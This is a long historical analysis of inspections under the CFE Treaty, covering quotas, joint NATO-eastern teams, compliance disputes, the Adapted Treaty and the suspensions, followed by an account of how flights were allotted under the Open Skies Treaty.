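In January 1993, six months after inspections began, the committee invited the eastern states to send guests as well. A Czech inspector joined an American team in Hungary that April, and a Russian joined another American team at Oradea, Romania, in September 1994. Harahan and Kuhn's *The CFE Treaty* reports that nearly all of NATO's teams became multinational within months. In the 18 months to September 1994, joint teams of allied and eastern inspectors carried out almost 200 inspections, according to NATO (1994).

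NATO opened its training courses to eastern inspectors in 1993. The committee also held yearly seminars for the heads of the verification agencies, and the general in charge of Russia's agency spoke at the one that November. In 1994 the states parties agreed to share their inspection data, and the VERITY database eventually held information from almost all of them.

Joint teams made the line between the two groups less important. The Russian guest who went to Oradea was inspecting Romania, a member of his own treaty group. But the United States led the team, so the visit used an American inspection slot and did not count towards the five inspections Russia could make in Romania that year.

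### The eastern group without a committee

The eastern states divided their weapons limits in Budapest on 3 November 1990, while the Warsaw Pact still existed. Its military structures dissolved the following March. In *When the Past Meets the Future*, Zellner and Dunay (1998) contrast NATO, a real alliance, with an eastern group that was only "a fictitious unity". In their account, the western states divided the treaty's burdens fairly easily, while the former Pact members, and later the Soviet successors, fought "lively battles" over the allocation of both weapons and inspections. In 1991, the Soviet Union claimed half of the eastern group's active inspection quota, leaving the other five states to share the rest.

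By the mid-1990s the eastern states were not using all the inspections they were allowed. In the second 120-day check they made 183 of a possible 254 inspections of NATO forces, or 72 per cent, while NATO made 246 of a possible 247. Lack of money and staff is a more likely explanation for the 71 unused inspections than quarrels over who should make them. Poland had authorised a verification agency of 85 people and Hungary had only a small section in its armed forces, whereas Germany's centre had 400 people by 1992, according to *New National Verification Agencies* in Harahan and Kuhn. Eastern teams also tried to save money by visiting as many sites as possible on each trip.

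The eastern states' right to inspect one another had worried Western officials from the start. In November 1990 a non-American official told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that a Romanian inspection of Soviet territory, for example, would apparently leave NATO one fewer inspection.

Some eastern states did use the right. In May 1994 a Bulgarian team inspected a site in Romania with an American major as its guest, the first American to join a team led by a former Pact state. However, such visits cannot have taken many inspections away from NATO in the second 120-day check. If the eastern states had to accept 247 inspections in all and NATO made 246 of them, their neighbours in the group made at most one. NATO could have lost more only if it had already subtracted eastern visits before arriving at 247.

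### How many inspections took place

The two 120-day checks have the most detailed figures:

| Period | Inspections | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 1992 | By all states | about 450 | NATO (1993) |
| July–November 1992 | By the United States, of eastern sites | 44 | Harahan and Kuhn |
| July–November 1992 | By eastern states, of American sites | 23 | Harahan and Kuhn |
| November 1995–March 1996 | By NATO states, of eastern sites | 246 | Harahan and Kuhn |
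| November 1995–March 1996 | By eastern states, of NATO sites | 183 | Harahan and Kuhn |
| November 1995–March 1996 | By eastern states, of American sites | 11 | Harahan and Kuhn |

If NATO carried out nearly all of the 251 inspections it had planned for 1992, the eastern states made about 200 in that period, including any visits to one another. Based on the 1991 figures, NATO had to accept about 380 inspections, so the eastern states would have used little more than half of those available to them. They also started later. A Russian team made the first eastern inspection on 13 August, four weeks after the Canadians had arrived in Russia, visiting a Canadian site in Germany and then an American one.

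The possible totals for 1995–96 also show how far the armies had shrunk. At a quota of 20 per cent, they imply about 1,240 objects in the eastern group and 1,270 in NATO, down from 1,507 and 1,899 in early 1991. The United States had only 61 objects left in Europe and expected 12 inspections.

Totals for longer periods are harder to compare. Harahan and Kuhn give more than 2,500 inspections by November 1995, but they include visits to watch states destroy weapons, and those visits had no quota. Zellner and Dunay put the total at about 3,000 a few years later, and NATO (2003) puts it at more than 3,500 by May 2003. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE Treaty at a Glance* gives about 6,000 by the end of 2008, while Simonet (2025) gives more than 5,500 over twenty years. The pace of inspections is unlikely to have risen as sharply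 after 2003 as these figures imply. Some of the totals may leave out the visits to destruction sites.

### New allies in the old group

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. When officials from all 30 states parties met at NATO in February 2000, 19 of the states were allies and 11 were not, according to NATO (2000). Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia joined in 2004, which brought the number of allies among the states parties to 22. The eight still outside NATO were those that had divided the Soviet share at Tashkent.

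The new allies stayed in the eastern group, where the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text lists the former Pact states by name. The treaty provided for an extraordinary conference if a state announced that it was leaving one group for the other, according to the American Senate's report on the treaty, *Inspections and Verification*. But if Poland had moved, its tanks would have counted towards the western ceilings, and other allies might have had to give up part of their national limits to make room.

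The treaty's limits therefore no longer matched the alliances. The original ceilings allowed each group 78,800 pieces of equipment in the five categories. According to the Arms Control Association, the 22 NATO allies had a combined limit of 101,697 in January 2007, because six of them had brought limits from the eastern group. Russia could complain that the treaty permitted an imbalance, but the allies actually held 61,281 pieces, well below even the original ceiling for one group.

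Enlargement also reversed the effect of the limit on inspections within a group. The limit was meant to restrain allies, but it now applied to inspections between Russia and new NATO members and not to those between new and old members. Poland could inspect Russia no more than five times a year, because both belonged to the eastern group. It could inspect Germany more often, subject to its active quota and the rule that no state could take more than half of Germany's places. Each Polish inspection of Germany used up a place that Russia might have wanted. Only the general ban on eluding verification prohibited allies from exploiting this.

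### What the Adapted Treaty would have changed

Governments had seen the problem well before 1999. The simplest option Zellner and Dunay describe was to keep both groups purely for the purposes of the treaty, which would have needed no amendment. One negotiator in Vienna dismissed this as a kind of "political science fiction", and NATO dropped it early, partly because Russia objected. The treaty nevertheless worked this way after enlargement, because the agreement meant to replace the groups never entered into force.

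In April 1996 Russia proposed to redefine a group as two or more states with a joint military command. Only NATO would have met the definition. The alliance would have had a collective ceiling, and states outside it would have had only national ones. From Moscow's point of view, it made sense to count the allies' weapons together, since they would fight together. Each new NATO member would have meant another round of cuts and transfers among the existing ones. Zellner and Dunay thought the first enlargement would then probably have been the last. Russia also wanted to ban foreign forces from any country that had none in November 1995. That would have kept NATO troops out of the new member states but let Russian troops stay in Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine.

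In February 1997, NATO proposed abolishing the groups and giving each state two ceilings. A national ceiling would limit the weapons a state owned anywhere in the treaty's area. A territorial ceiling would limit the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, whoever owned them. To ease Russian concerns, NATO promised that its sixteen members' national ceilings for these ground weapons would add up to significantly less than the old group ceiling. Most of the reduction would have come from allowances the allies were not using.

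Suppose a state has a national ceiling and a territorial ceiling of 1,000 tanks each and keeps 800 of its own tanks at home. Its allies can station up to 200 tanks there. If they want to station 300, the host can remove 100 of its own tanks, or persuade another state to lower its territorial ceiling by 100 so that the host can raise its territorial ceiling by the same amount. If the host joins an alliance, neither ceiling changes.

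Talks on adapting the treaty began in January 1997 with a target of 20 months and took 34. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (19 November 1999) set national and territorial ceilings. These solved the legal problem of enlargement, because no group total could go out of balance when a state changed sides, but the political objection remained. Govan (2022), in *Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, argues that when a treaty balances two sides and a state then changes sides, the disadvantaged side will claim that the agreement no longer serves its interests. He thinks this happened to both the original treaty and the adapted one.

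The states had agreed in 1996 that the adaptation should leave the provisions on verification unchanged. This was possible for passive quotas, which depended only on each state's own objects. But the division of active quotas and the limit of five inspections relied on the groups, so a treaty without groups needed a new way to decide who could inspect whom. The Joint Consultative Group was the only treaty body that included all the states, and any one of them could block a decision there.

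### Blocs or coordination

The passive quotas worked without blocs, and their formula did not have to change when the Warsaw Pact ended, the Soviet Union broke up and NATO enlarged. Zellner and Dunay point out that the 1992 agreement on troop numbers, which most of the same states accepted, already used national ceilings instead of group limits, though governments attached little importance to it and so had less reason to resist.

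Active quotas needed some way to settle competing claims, but a working alliance does not appear to have been essential, since the eastern states made 183 inspections in four months with no common command or policy. NATO's higher rate of quota use is weak evidence for the value of its committee, because the allies also had more money and larger agencies, and had been training inspectors for longer. Better evidence is that the committee kept the allies' inspections from conflicting and allowed one government to benefit from another's visits. In 1993 and 1994 NATO extended joint teams, training and data-sharing to states outside the alliance, including Russia, without requiring the participants to defend one another.

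Even so, the eastern states joined arrangements that NATO had designed and continued to run. The allies' original bargain had also depended on trust. A small ally could give up its inspections because it expected the Americans to take its inspectors along and share what they found. Hungary or Poland would have had much less reason to give up an inspection to Moscow in 1991, when Soviet troops were still leaving their territory.

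## CFE disputes: what inspections found and what they could not settle

CFE inspectors had their clearest success in monitoring other states' weapons reductions. By May 1996 the states parties had taken more than 58,000 pieces of equipment out of service under the treaty, according to their own *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996). President Clinton gave a lower figure for verified reductions, more than 50,000, in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). Either figure is most of the 72,000 pieces that the states eventually destroyed.

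Each state that had declared more weapons in the treaty's area than its national limit had to remove a quarter of the excess within 16 months of the treaty taking effect, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of it within 40. The treaty text, on the Federation of American Scientists website, allowed a state to cut up a tank, convert it for civilian use, put it on display or use it as a target. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks and had a limit of 13,150, so it had to give up about 7,500. If it had kept another thousand tanks west of the Urals until the treaty was signed, it would have had to give up a thousand more.

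### Equipment east of the Urals

*Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, by Harahan and Kuhn, reports that the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area during the last months of the negotiations. Nothing prohibited this, since no state had yet signed the treaty, but no other state did the same, and some observers suspected the Soviet Union of trying to get round the limits. Soviet diplomats said that destroying the weapons would cost too much and that the army needed them on the Chinese border. *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, a critical commentary from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argued that a government worried about costs could stop building an average of 3,400 tanks a year.

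Inspectors had no right to inspect the weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals. In June 1991 the Soviet government pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 of them by the end of 1995: 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles. It accepted no inspections of this work and promised only to leave "sufficient visible evidence". In a parallel agreement, American and Soviet negotiators used that phrase to mean that the results should be visible from satellites or Open Skies aircraft.

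Russia inherited the pledge and fell behind schedule. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that his government could not afford to finish. He asked for three more years and said that weather and neglect had already made the weapons useless. The group discussed the request without reaching agreement. In May 1996 the states accepted a new target date of 2000. Russia offered to display tanks with their hatches and engine covers open and to invite foreign experts to examine a random sample at their own expense. If it could not eliminate all 6,000 tanks in time, it could postpone eliminating up to 2,300 of them by first scrapping the same number of additional armoured vehicles.

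Russia said the delay was due to cost, so inspections might not have made Russia act faster. But without a right to inspect, other governments could not check Kharchenko's claim about the condition of the equipment until Russia invited them.

### Naval infantry and coastal defence

When the 22 signatories exchanged data in November 1990, the Soviet list left out more than 6,000 weapons inside the treaty's area. They belonged to units of the naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence and some smaller organisations. Moscow argued that the treaty's counting rules did not cover such units. The other 21 signatories rejected this, and many, including the United States, stopped work on ratification. In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count some of the weapons but still excluded almost 5,500.

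No inspections had taken place yet. They would not have settled the dispute, because the Soviet government had supplied the numbers itself and the disagreement was about whether the treaty limited those weapons.

The signatories settled the dispute at a special conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union could keep its naval infantry and coastal defence equipment but had to remove an equal amount from its forces: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that a settlement was possible only if neither side formally gave up its interpretation. The drafters therefore wrote about weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited them. They also agreed that in future a state could not exempt a weapon merely by assigning it to a different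 service.

Half of the tanks, or 466.5, had to be destroyed within the treaty's area. The Soviet negotiators called it absurd to destroy half a tank and accepted 467.

Verification was weaker for units that kept their weapons, because other states had to rely on challenge inspections, which the host could refuse. Soviet negotiators said that systematic refusals would break their promise of effective verification. The Arms Control Association reported that in the late 1990s the American government found that Russia and Ukraine were well below the limits for these forces but had not completed the reductions promised in 1991. Ukraine's share was still outstanding in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011). The other signatories had obtained the promise in under seven months by withholding ratification, but once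 they had ratified, they had no comparable way to make the successor states carry it out.

### The flank limits

The treaty limited each group of states to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units at the northern and southern ends of Europe, to stop either alliance from massing forces there. After the Soviet successor states divided their share, Russia could keep 700 tanks and 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units in its two flank districts, Leningrad and the North Caucasus. It could keep more in storage, but its generals wanted them in service. In June 1993 the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, said the limits had to change so that the army could field another mechanised division.

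Ukraine supported Russia because the rule made Ukraine keep 60 per cent of its forces on 40 per cent of its territory. Turkey and Norway, which bordered the Russian districts, objected strongly. Harahan and Kuhn record that Russia raised the issue in the Joint Consultative Group throughout 1994 and that the group took no action.

Russia attacked the separatists in Chechnya that December and sent more than 40,000 soldiers and police into the region within a month. By spring its equipment there far exceeded the limits. No inspection was needed to discover this, because Russia itself reported 4,397 armoured combat vehicles in the original flank area for January 1996. Its two districts were entitled to only 580 in active units and 800 in storage.

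On 17 November 1995, when the limits became binding, the 30 states parties issued a joint statement identifying the states that had not met their obligations, including Russia. In May 1996 they agreed on the Flank Document, which removed several Russian regions from the flank zone, including Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan, and gave Russia until 31 May 1999 to meet the old limits in the smaller zone. In the meantime, the American government still considered Russia in breach.

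In exchange, Russia had to supply data on the area every six months and accept up to ten extra inspections a year at sites in the regions removed from the zone, or where it had promised to remove equipment. Ukraine had to accept one extra inspection in the Odessa region. The inspecting state paid for these inspections. Extra inspections at the sites could not outnumber ordinary quota inspections there in the same year, so other states had to use four quota inspections in those areas to get four extra ones.

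These inspections helped Russia's neighbours accept a larger force nearby, but they also led to new disputes between the parties. In 2006 Russia refused to count an American inspection as an extra visit instead of a quota inspection, and in 2007 it turned away a British inspection team on grounds that the United States considered improper.

Several smaller states worried more about two clauses than about the numbers. The clauses let Russia make full use of temporary deployments and negotiate for parts of other successor states' shares. Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan each attached a statement to the conference's results. Moldova pointed out that its constitution prohibited foreign troops. Azerbaijan also obtained a joint understanding with the United States, published in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, that the document gave no state a right to deploy forces in another country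 without that country's consent.

Russia never fully met the revised limits. Its last data before it suspended the treaty in 2007 showed that it exceeded most of them but was within the higher limits of the 1999 Adapted Treaty. The U.S. Department of State objected that Russia was behaving as if that agreement were already in force.

### Weapons outside government control

CFE inspections needed a host government that could give inspectors access to a base and account for what was inside, which parts of the former Soviet Union lacked. In the 1996 Final Document, the states expressed concern about treaty-limited equipment that was "unaccounted for and uncontrolled" and promised to look for political solutions.

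Much of this equipment was connected with the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, an area inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders that Armenian forces controlled. Azerbaijan was legally the host but could not admit inspectors to the area, and fighting at times kept them out of other parts of the Caucasus. Separatist authorities in Moldova's Transnistria region had acquired Soviet weapons, and in October 2009 the Moldovan ambassador was still asking for these weapons to be removed.

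The evidence against Armenia was incomplete. American officials wrote of Armenia's "apparent" failure to report weapons received from Russia between 1994 and 1996 and of "possible" undeclared holdings. NATO teams inspected Armenian forces five times in the first eleven months of 2010 without resolving either issue.

Azerbaijan, by contrast, declared in its data for January 2010 that it was over its limits by more than 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces. It said it could not meet some obligations while part of its territory was under occupation. Armenia and Azerbaijan had also both failed to declare or complete their required reductions, so the eight successor states together had not made all the cuts the Soviet Union would have owed. The American government doubted that Armenia would resolve its main violations unless the conflict between the two countries was settled, and the treaty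 had no means of settling it.

### Who decided whether a state had complied

The Joint Consultative Group could discuss any dispute about how states applied the treaty, but it decided by consensus, so a formal finding against a state needed that state's agreement. The joint statement of November 1995 shows that such agreement was possible, at least when the facts were plain and every government expected further negotiations. In most cases, each state reached its own conclusion and tried to persuade the others.

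The United States has a particularly detailed public record because its Senate required an annual report on every party. For 2010 the State Department certified 25 states as compliant, including all the NATO parties and the United States itself. It withheld certification from five:

| State | Main American finding | NATO inspections, to 30 November 2010 | The state's position or response |
|---|---|---|---|
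| Armenia | Apparently unreported weapons, and forces in Azerbaijan | 5 | Did not change its positions |
| Azerbaijan | More than 300 weapons above its limits | 4 | Conflict prevented full compliance |
| Belarus | Problems with access and site diagrams | 10, of which 5 were paid visits above quota | The host decides a site's boundary |
| Russia | Supplied no data and refused inspection | 0, after 31 requests | Had suspended the treaty |
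| Ukraine | One artillery piece too many in active units, and unfinished naval reductions | 21, of which 8 were paid visits above quota | Had cut the artillery excess from 33 pieces |

The number of inspections had little to do with how serious the problem was. Ukraine and Belarus received more inspections than their quotas required because they admitted additional teams that covered their own costs, while Russia received none.

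The dispute with Belarus was about where a declared site ended. The United States held that the boundary followed the outermost fence, wall or natural feature, while Belarus said the host could draw it. Belarus's reading would let a host exclude a shed just inside the fence from inspection by leaving it off the site diagram. In 1996 the treaty's parties had asked the Joint Consultative Group to settle the rules for site diagrams, along with those for photography and the rounding of quotas, but the United States and Belarus still disagreed about the boundary in 2010.

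The same 1996 list included ambulances built on the chassis of armoured vehicles. In July 1997 Russia left more than 180 armoured vehicles out of its data by classifying them as ambulances, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia also never listed its Presidential Guard Regiment's equipment, which the United States thought the treaty covered. Inspectors could establish what a vehicle looked like, but the two governments would still have had to agree on whether it counted under the treaty.

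Russia also made accusations against NATO. American officials complained that Russian negotiators answered questions about compliance by reviving unsubstantiated allegations. In its 2023 notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the Treaty Database, Russia said that NATO had repeatedly exceeded or circumvented the group limits by admitting new members and stationing older members' weapons on their territory, although Washington had certified those allies as compliant.

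The two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same data because Russia counted the new members' weapons with NATO's and the treaty did not. The allies kept far fewer weapons than they were allowed, so Russia could argue more convincingly that the treaty's groups no longer matched Europe's alliances than that NATO had too many weapons.

The State Department concluded that none of the compliance problems in its 2011 report was militarily significant for the United States or NATO as a whole. It added that Armenia's violations might matter a great deal to Azerbaijan, and Azerbaijan's to Armenia, and that any state with unwanted foreign troops on its soil had reason to regard their presence as significant. To reach a joint verdict on military significance, the parties would have had to agree on whose security to consider.

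### From the Adapted Treaty to the suspensions

The states signed the Adapted Treaty at the Istanbul summit in November 1999, where Russia also made commitments about its forces in Moldova and Georgia. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NATO governments refused to ratify the treaty until Russia fulfilled those commitments. Russia replied that it had done what was necessary and that the allies had no good reason to wait. It also complained that neither version of the treaty covered the Baltic states, which had joined NATO.

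In Moldova, Russia met the first part of its promise by withdrawing or destroying all its declared treaty-limited equipment there by the deadline at the end of 2001. But it left soldiers to guard an ammunition depot and serve as peacekeepers. From 2005, the Moldovan government repeatedly asked for an international mission to replace them. The United States argued that the treaty's ban on stationing forces without consent applied to soldiers as well as tanks and made no exception for peacekeepers. Inspectors could count the equipment, but they had no authority to decide whether the ban covered the remaining soldiers.

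On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the CFE Treaty from 12 December. The treaty allows withdrawal on 150 days' notice when extraordinary events threaten a state's supreme interests, but it does not mention suspension. Russia argued that the right to leave permanently must include the right to leave temporarily. Six states lodged objections with the Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's records. Britain and Turkey reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach, and the United States said that Russia's obligations remained in force. No institution could rule on which position was correct.

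Russia stopped supplying data and refused every inspection, turning down 90 requests from NATO states by the end of November 2010. In August 2008 it also sent more forces into Georgia, and it kept many of them in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognised as independent.

The NATO states continued to give Russia their data for almost four years, hoping it would return. In 2010 all 30 parties and the six allies outside the treaty met six times to look for a framework for new negotiations but did not find one. On 22 November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands announced they would no longer send Russia data or notifications or accept its inspectors. Moldova did the same the following month. All four said they would continue to apply the treaty to its other parties.

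This partial suspension was possible because CFE inspections took place between individual states. Britain could turn away a Russian team and admit a Ukrainian one under the same Protocol. In October 2023 Belarus used the same method against two NATO members, suspending the treaty only towards Poland and the Czech Republic. Poland objected.

Russia announced in 2015 that it would stop attending the Joint Consultative Group, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). On 9 June 2023, more than a year after invading Ukraine, Russia gave notice of withdrawal. In the notice, it objected to NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the Adapted Treaty, and called Finland's accession and Sweden's application the last straw. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November.

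Over the next year the remaining NATO parties suspended the treaty one by one. Most cited the rule of international law that permits suspension when the circumstances essential to an agreement have fundamentally changed. Germany said that without Russia its obligations had become largely unilateral. The United States had rejected Russia's suspension in 2007, but argued that a full-scale invasion and the departure of the largest eastern party justified its own. Many governments chose suspension over withdrawal so that they could resume the treaty later. Georgia and Moldova also suspended it. Belarus suspended it in full in June 2024, and Kazakhstan suspended it in December 2025.

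The Treaty Database lists no suspension by Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine, so 26 of the 29 remaining parties have suspended the treaty. All three were among the states the United States judged non-compliant in 2010. The American reporting requirement continued after the inspections ended, and in April 2025 the U.S. Department of State (2025) was still promising Congress a separate report on CFE compliance during 2024.

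New negotiations looked unlikely at the end of 2026. Großwald's *Signal No. 188 · Kremlin readout* (2026) reported that in November the Kremlin was still asking NATO to return to its 1997 military posture. On 5 December Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, said that conventional arms talks with the West were not viable until the parties addressed the causes of the security crisis, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

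### Whether a ruling or an inspectorate would have helped

One explanation for the collapse is that nobody had the authority to rule on violations, which is convincing for some of the smaller disputes. An arbitrator could have decided where a Belarusian site ended or when an armoured vehicle counted as an ambulance, and neither government would have lost much by accepting the decision. A ruling on whether peacekeepers needed Moldova's consent might also have made Russia's position harder to defend.

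It is less clear how a ruling would have helped in the disputes that did the most damage. Russia itself reported its flank forces, all 30 states identified it as non-compliant in 1995, and it openly refused inspections in 2007. The 1991 dispute over naval infantry was a real disagreement about the treaty's meaning, but the signatories settled it without a judge because the Soviet Union wanted the others to ratify. A tribunal also could not have made NATO parliaments ratify the Adapted Treaty. In its withdrawal notice, Russia itself described the promise to speed up ratification as a political commitment.

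A second explanation is that no inspectorate could have kept a major power in the treaty. Russia's stated reasons support this, since it did not complain about inspections in its withdrawal notice. A standing body would also have needed Russia's permission to enter, just as the IAEA needs Iran's and has lost access there. Its reports on Transnistria or Abkhazia might have been harder for Moscow to dismiss than NATO's, but only if the authorities there had let it in. However, governments do not always give their real reasons, and one treaty is not enough evidence to show what every possible inspectorate would have achieved.

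The history of the flank limits suggests that the treaty's terms mattered more. In 1996 Russia was far above its limits, but it stayed in the treaty and accepted extra inspections after the other states agreed to redraw the map of the flank zone. The states negotiated another revision, the Adapted Treaty, in 1999, but it never took effect. By 2010 Russian officials were saying that they would consider only the Adapted Treaty, not a return to the original. NATO governments could have removed that objection by ratifying the Adapted Treaty, but they would have given up much of their leverage over the troops Russia kept in Moldova and Georgia without those countries' consent.

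## The Open Skies Treaty: how flights were allotted and shared

The CFE Treaty placed every member in one of two groups left over from the Cold War. The Open Skies Treaty, which most of the same states signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, gave each state its own quota of flights. A committee of all the states allotted the flights, and states could choose to form groups. In practice the NATO members still acted together, and nearly every state wanted to fly over Russia.

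### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty among many states

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither government need fear a surprise attack. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argue that the United States had more to gain, because the Soviet Union was a closed society and American planners lacked accurate information about targets there. Premier Nikolai Bulganin objected that both countries were large enough to hide anything, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other states. Jones (2014), in *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"*, an account of his history of the treaty, writes that the Soviet Union refused largely out of fear, though its refusal looked at the time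 like evidence of bad intentions. The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, and in 1960 the Soviet Union shot one down.

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in a speech on 12 May 1989. His staff had planned another bargain between the two superpowers, but the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, pointed out the advantages of including other states, so Bush invited both alliances. He had not briefed the NATO allies beforehand. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that the United States could tolerate about one Warsaw Pact flight a week.

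The United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arrangement between the two alliances. France wanted one between individual states, because the Warsaw Pact members that leaned towards the West might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. The United States accepted the French view during the second round of talks, in Budapest in the spring of 1990. By then the Pact's smaller members were openly taking their own positions.

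The negotiators also disagreed over whose aircraft would make the flights and who would receive the pictures. The dispute over aircraft had also arisen at Stockholm in 1986, where the Soviet Union wanted inspectors to use the host's aircraft, NATO wanted them to bring their own, and the neutral states offered theirs as a compromise. The Stockholm document left the choice to the two states involved. For Open Skies, the Soviet military feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. In 1990 the American and Soviet foreign ministers reached a compromise in which the Soviet Union would open its whole territory and any host could insist that visitors use an aircraft it supplied. Moscow also demanded equal access to the information the flights collected. Several governments were unenthusiastic, but they eventually agreed that every member could obtain the images.

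Attempts to include aerial monitoring in the CFE Treaty had meanwhile failed. The United States and Canada thought it could replace 25 to 30 per cent of ground inspections, but Germany and Britain feared negotiating it would delay the treaty. A separate agreement became more urgent after the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where CFE inspectors could not go. Moscow became more flexible after the failed coup of August 1991, and negotiators finished the text in March 1992.

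The treaty took almost ten more years to enter into force. It needed 20 ratifications, including those of every state with a quota of eight or more flights, so any one of those states could delay it. Ukraine ratified in 2000 and Russia and Belarus in 2001, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 2002. Before then, the signatories made more than 350 trial flights.

### A fixed number of flights for each state

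Annex A of the treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets the passive quotas, the number of flights that each state must accept in a year:

| Flights a year | States |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia and Belarus together |
| 12 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine |
| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Denmark, Poland, Romania; Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together |
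| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
| 2 | Portugal |

The quotas add up to 225 flights. According to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020), they correspond roughly to the size of each state's territory. But the treaty gives no formula, and size does not explain every quota. Canada is slightly larger than the United States but has a quota of 12, the same as Britain's. Spain is larger than Italy but has a third of its quota. The quotas seem to be the result of bargaining in which political influence also mattered.

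Different limits on flight length partly make up for the differences in size. A flight over Germany can cover up to 1,200 kilometres, one over Bulgaria 660, and one from the northern Russian airfield of Vorkuta 6,500. If every flight covered the greatest distance allowed, foreign aircraft could fly 14,400 kilometres a year over Germany and 273,000 over Russia and Belarus. That is about 40 kilometres per thousand square kilometres of territory in Germany, but only 16 in Russia and Belarus. By this measure Germany was more exposed, although it accepted fewer than a third as many flights.

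Unlike a CFE quota, an Open Skies quota did not depend on how many regiments a state had. This removed an incentive to declare fewer regiments, but a country whose army had shrunk by half still had to accept as many flights as before.

### Who could fly over whom

Four rules governed a state's active quota, the number of flights it could make. The total could not exceed the state's passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept, so Portugal could make up to two flights a year and the United States up to 42. A state had the right to as many flights over another state as that state had over it. A state's flights over any one country could not exceed half of its own active quota or half of that country's passive quota, whichever was less. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, the committee of all the states parties, had to approve the distribution of flights every year.

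According to the German research institute SWP, the limit of one half meant that the United States and Russia could each make at most 21 flights a year over the other, and Germany and Russia could each make at most six. The treaty's text, however, sets the limit at half of a state's "total active quota", which it defines as the flights distributed to that state. In the first distribution the United States received nine flights, including one that it shared with Canada. Half of nine, rounded up, is five, yet Annex A gives the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus. The negotiators apparently meant half of the maximum.

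The commission reviewed the distribution each autumn for the following calendar year and decided by consensus. If the states could not agree within three weeks on a particular state's flights, that state kept its distribution from the year before. This fallback was meant to prevent one dispute from stopping all flights, but the 2018 flights still did not take place because the states failed to agree on quotas. A state could transfer its flights to another state only if the country to be overflown agreed. Under the CFE treaty, states could rearrange their inspections without the host's consent.

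Annex A contains the first distribution, which applied from the start of regular flights in August 2002 until the end of 2003. In the first few years, until the end of 2005, a state had to accept only 75 per cent of its quota, rounded down. The flights over some of the hosts show where the demand lay:

| Host | Flights it had to accept at 75 per cent | Flights that Annex A distributed |
|---|---|---|
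| Russia and Belarus | 31 | 28 |
| Ukraine | 9 | 9 |
| Hungary | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 9 | 5 |
| Britain | 9 | 3 |
| United States | 31 | 4 |
| Spain | 3 | 0 |

According to Dunay and colleagues, the states had reserved two of the three remaining flights over Russia and Belarus for Sweden and the third for Finland, both of which they expected to join the treaty. Ukraine's quota was full even though the United States shared a flight with Canada and Italy shared one with Turkey. Across all the hosts, Annex A distributed 89 of a possible 165 flights.

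None of the 89 flights was by one 1992 NATO member over another. Former Warsaw Pact states did receive flights over one another. Romania, for example, received flights over Bulgaria, Hungary and Ukraine, and Poland received one over Russia and Belarus. By the time regular flights began, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO. Annex A had given Canada, Denmark, Norway and the Benelux states one flight each over Poland, so these had all become flights between allies.

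### Too many requests for Russia, too few for everyone else

The shortage continued when the full quotas applied. Suppose that each of the sixteen states that belonged to NATO in 1992 asks for as many flights over Russia and Belarus as the limit of one half allows:

| Allies | Flights requested |
|---|---|
| United States | 21 |
| Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey, 6 each | 36 |
| Norway | 4 |
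| Denmark | 3 |
| The Benelux states together | 3 |
| Greece, Iceland and Spain, 2 each | 6 |
| Portugal | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** |

Only 42 places are available, before counting any requests from Poland, Ukraine or Sweden. The American share in practice was 16, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. That would leave 26 for the other allies, who could request 53.

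The same sixteen states have to accept 147 flights a year over their own territory. The other original signatories can make only 78 flights between them. Even if they made all of these over NATO countries, 69 of the 147 would be left, and only other NATO members could use them. NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another, as Graef notes, so these flights went unused.

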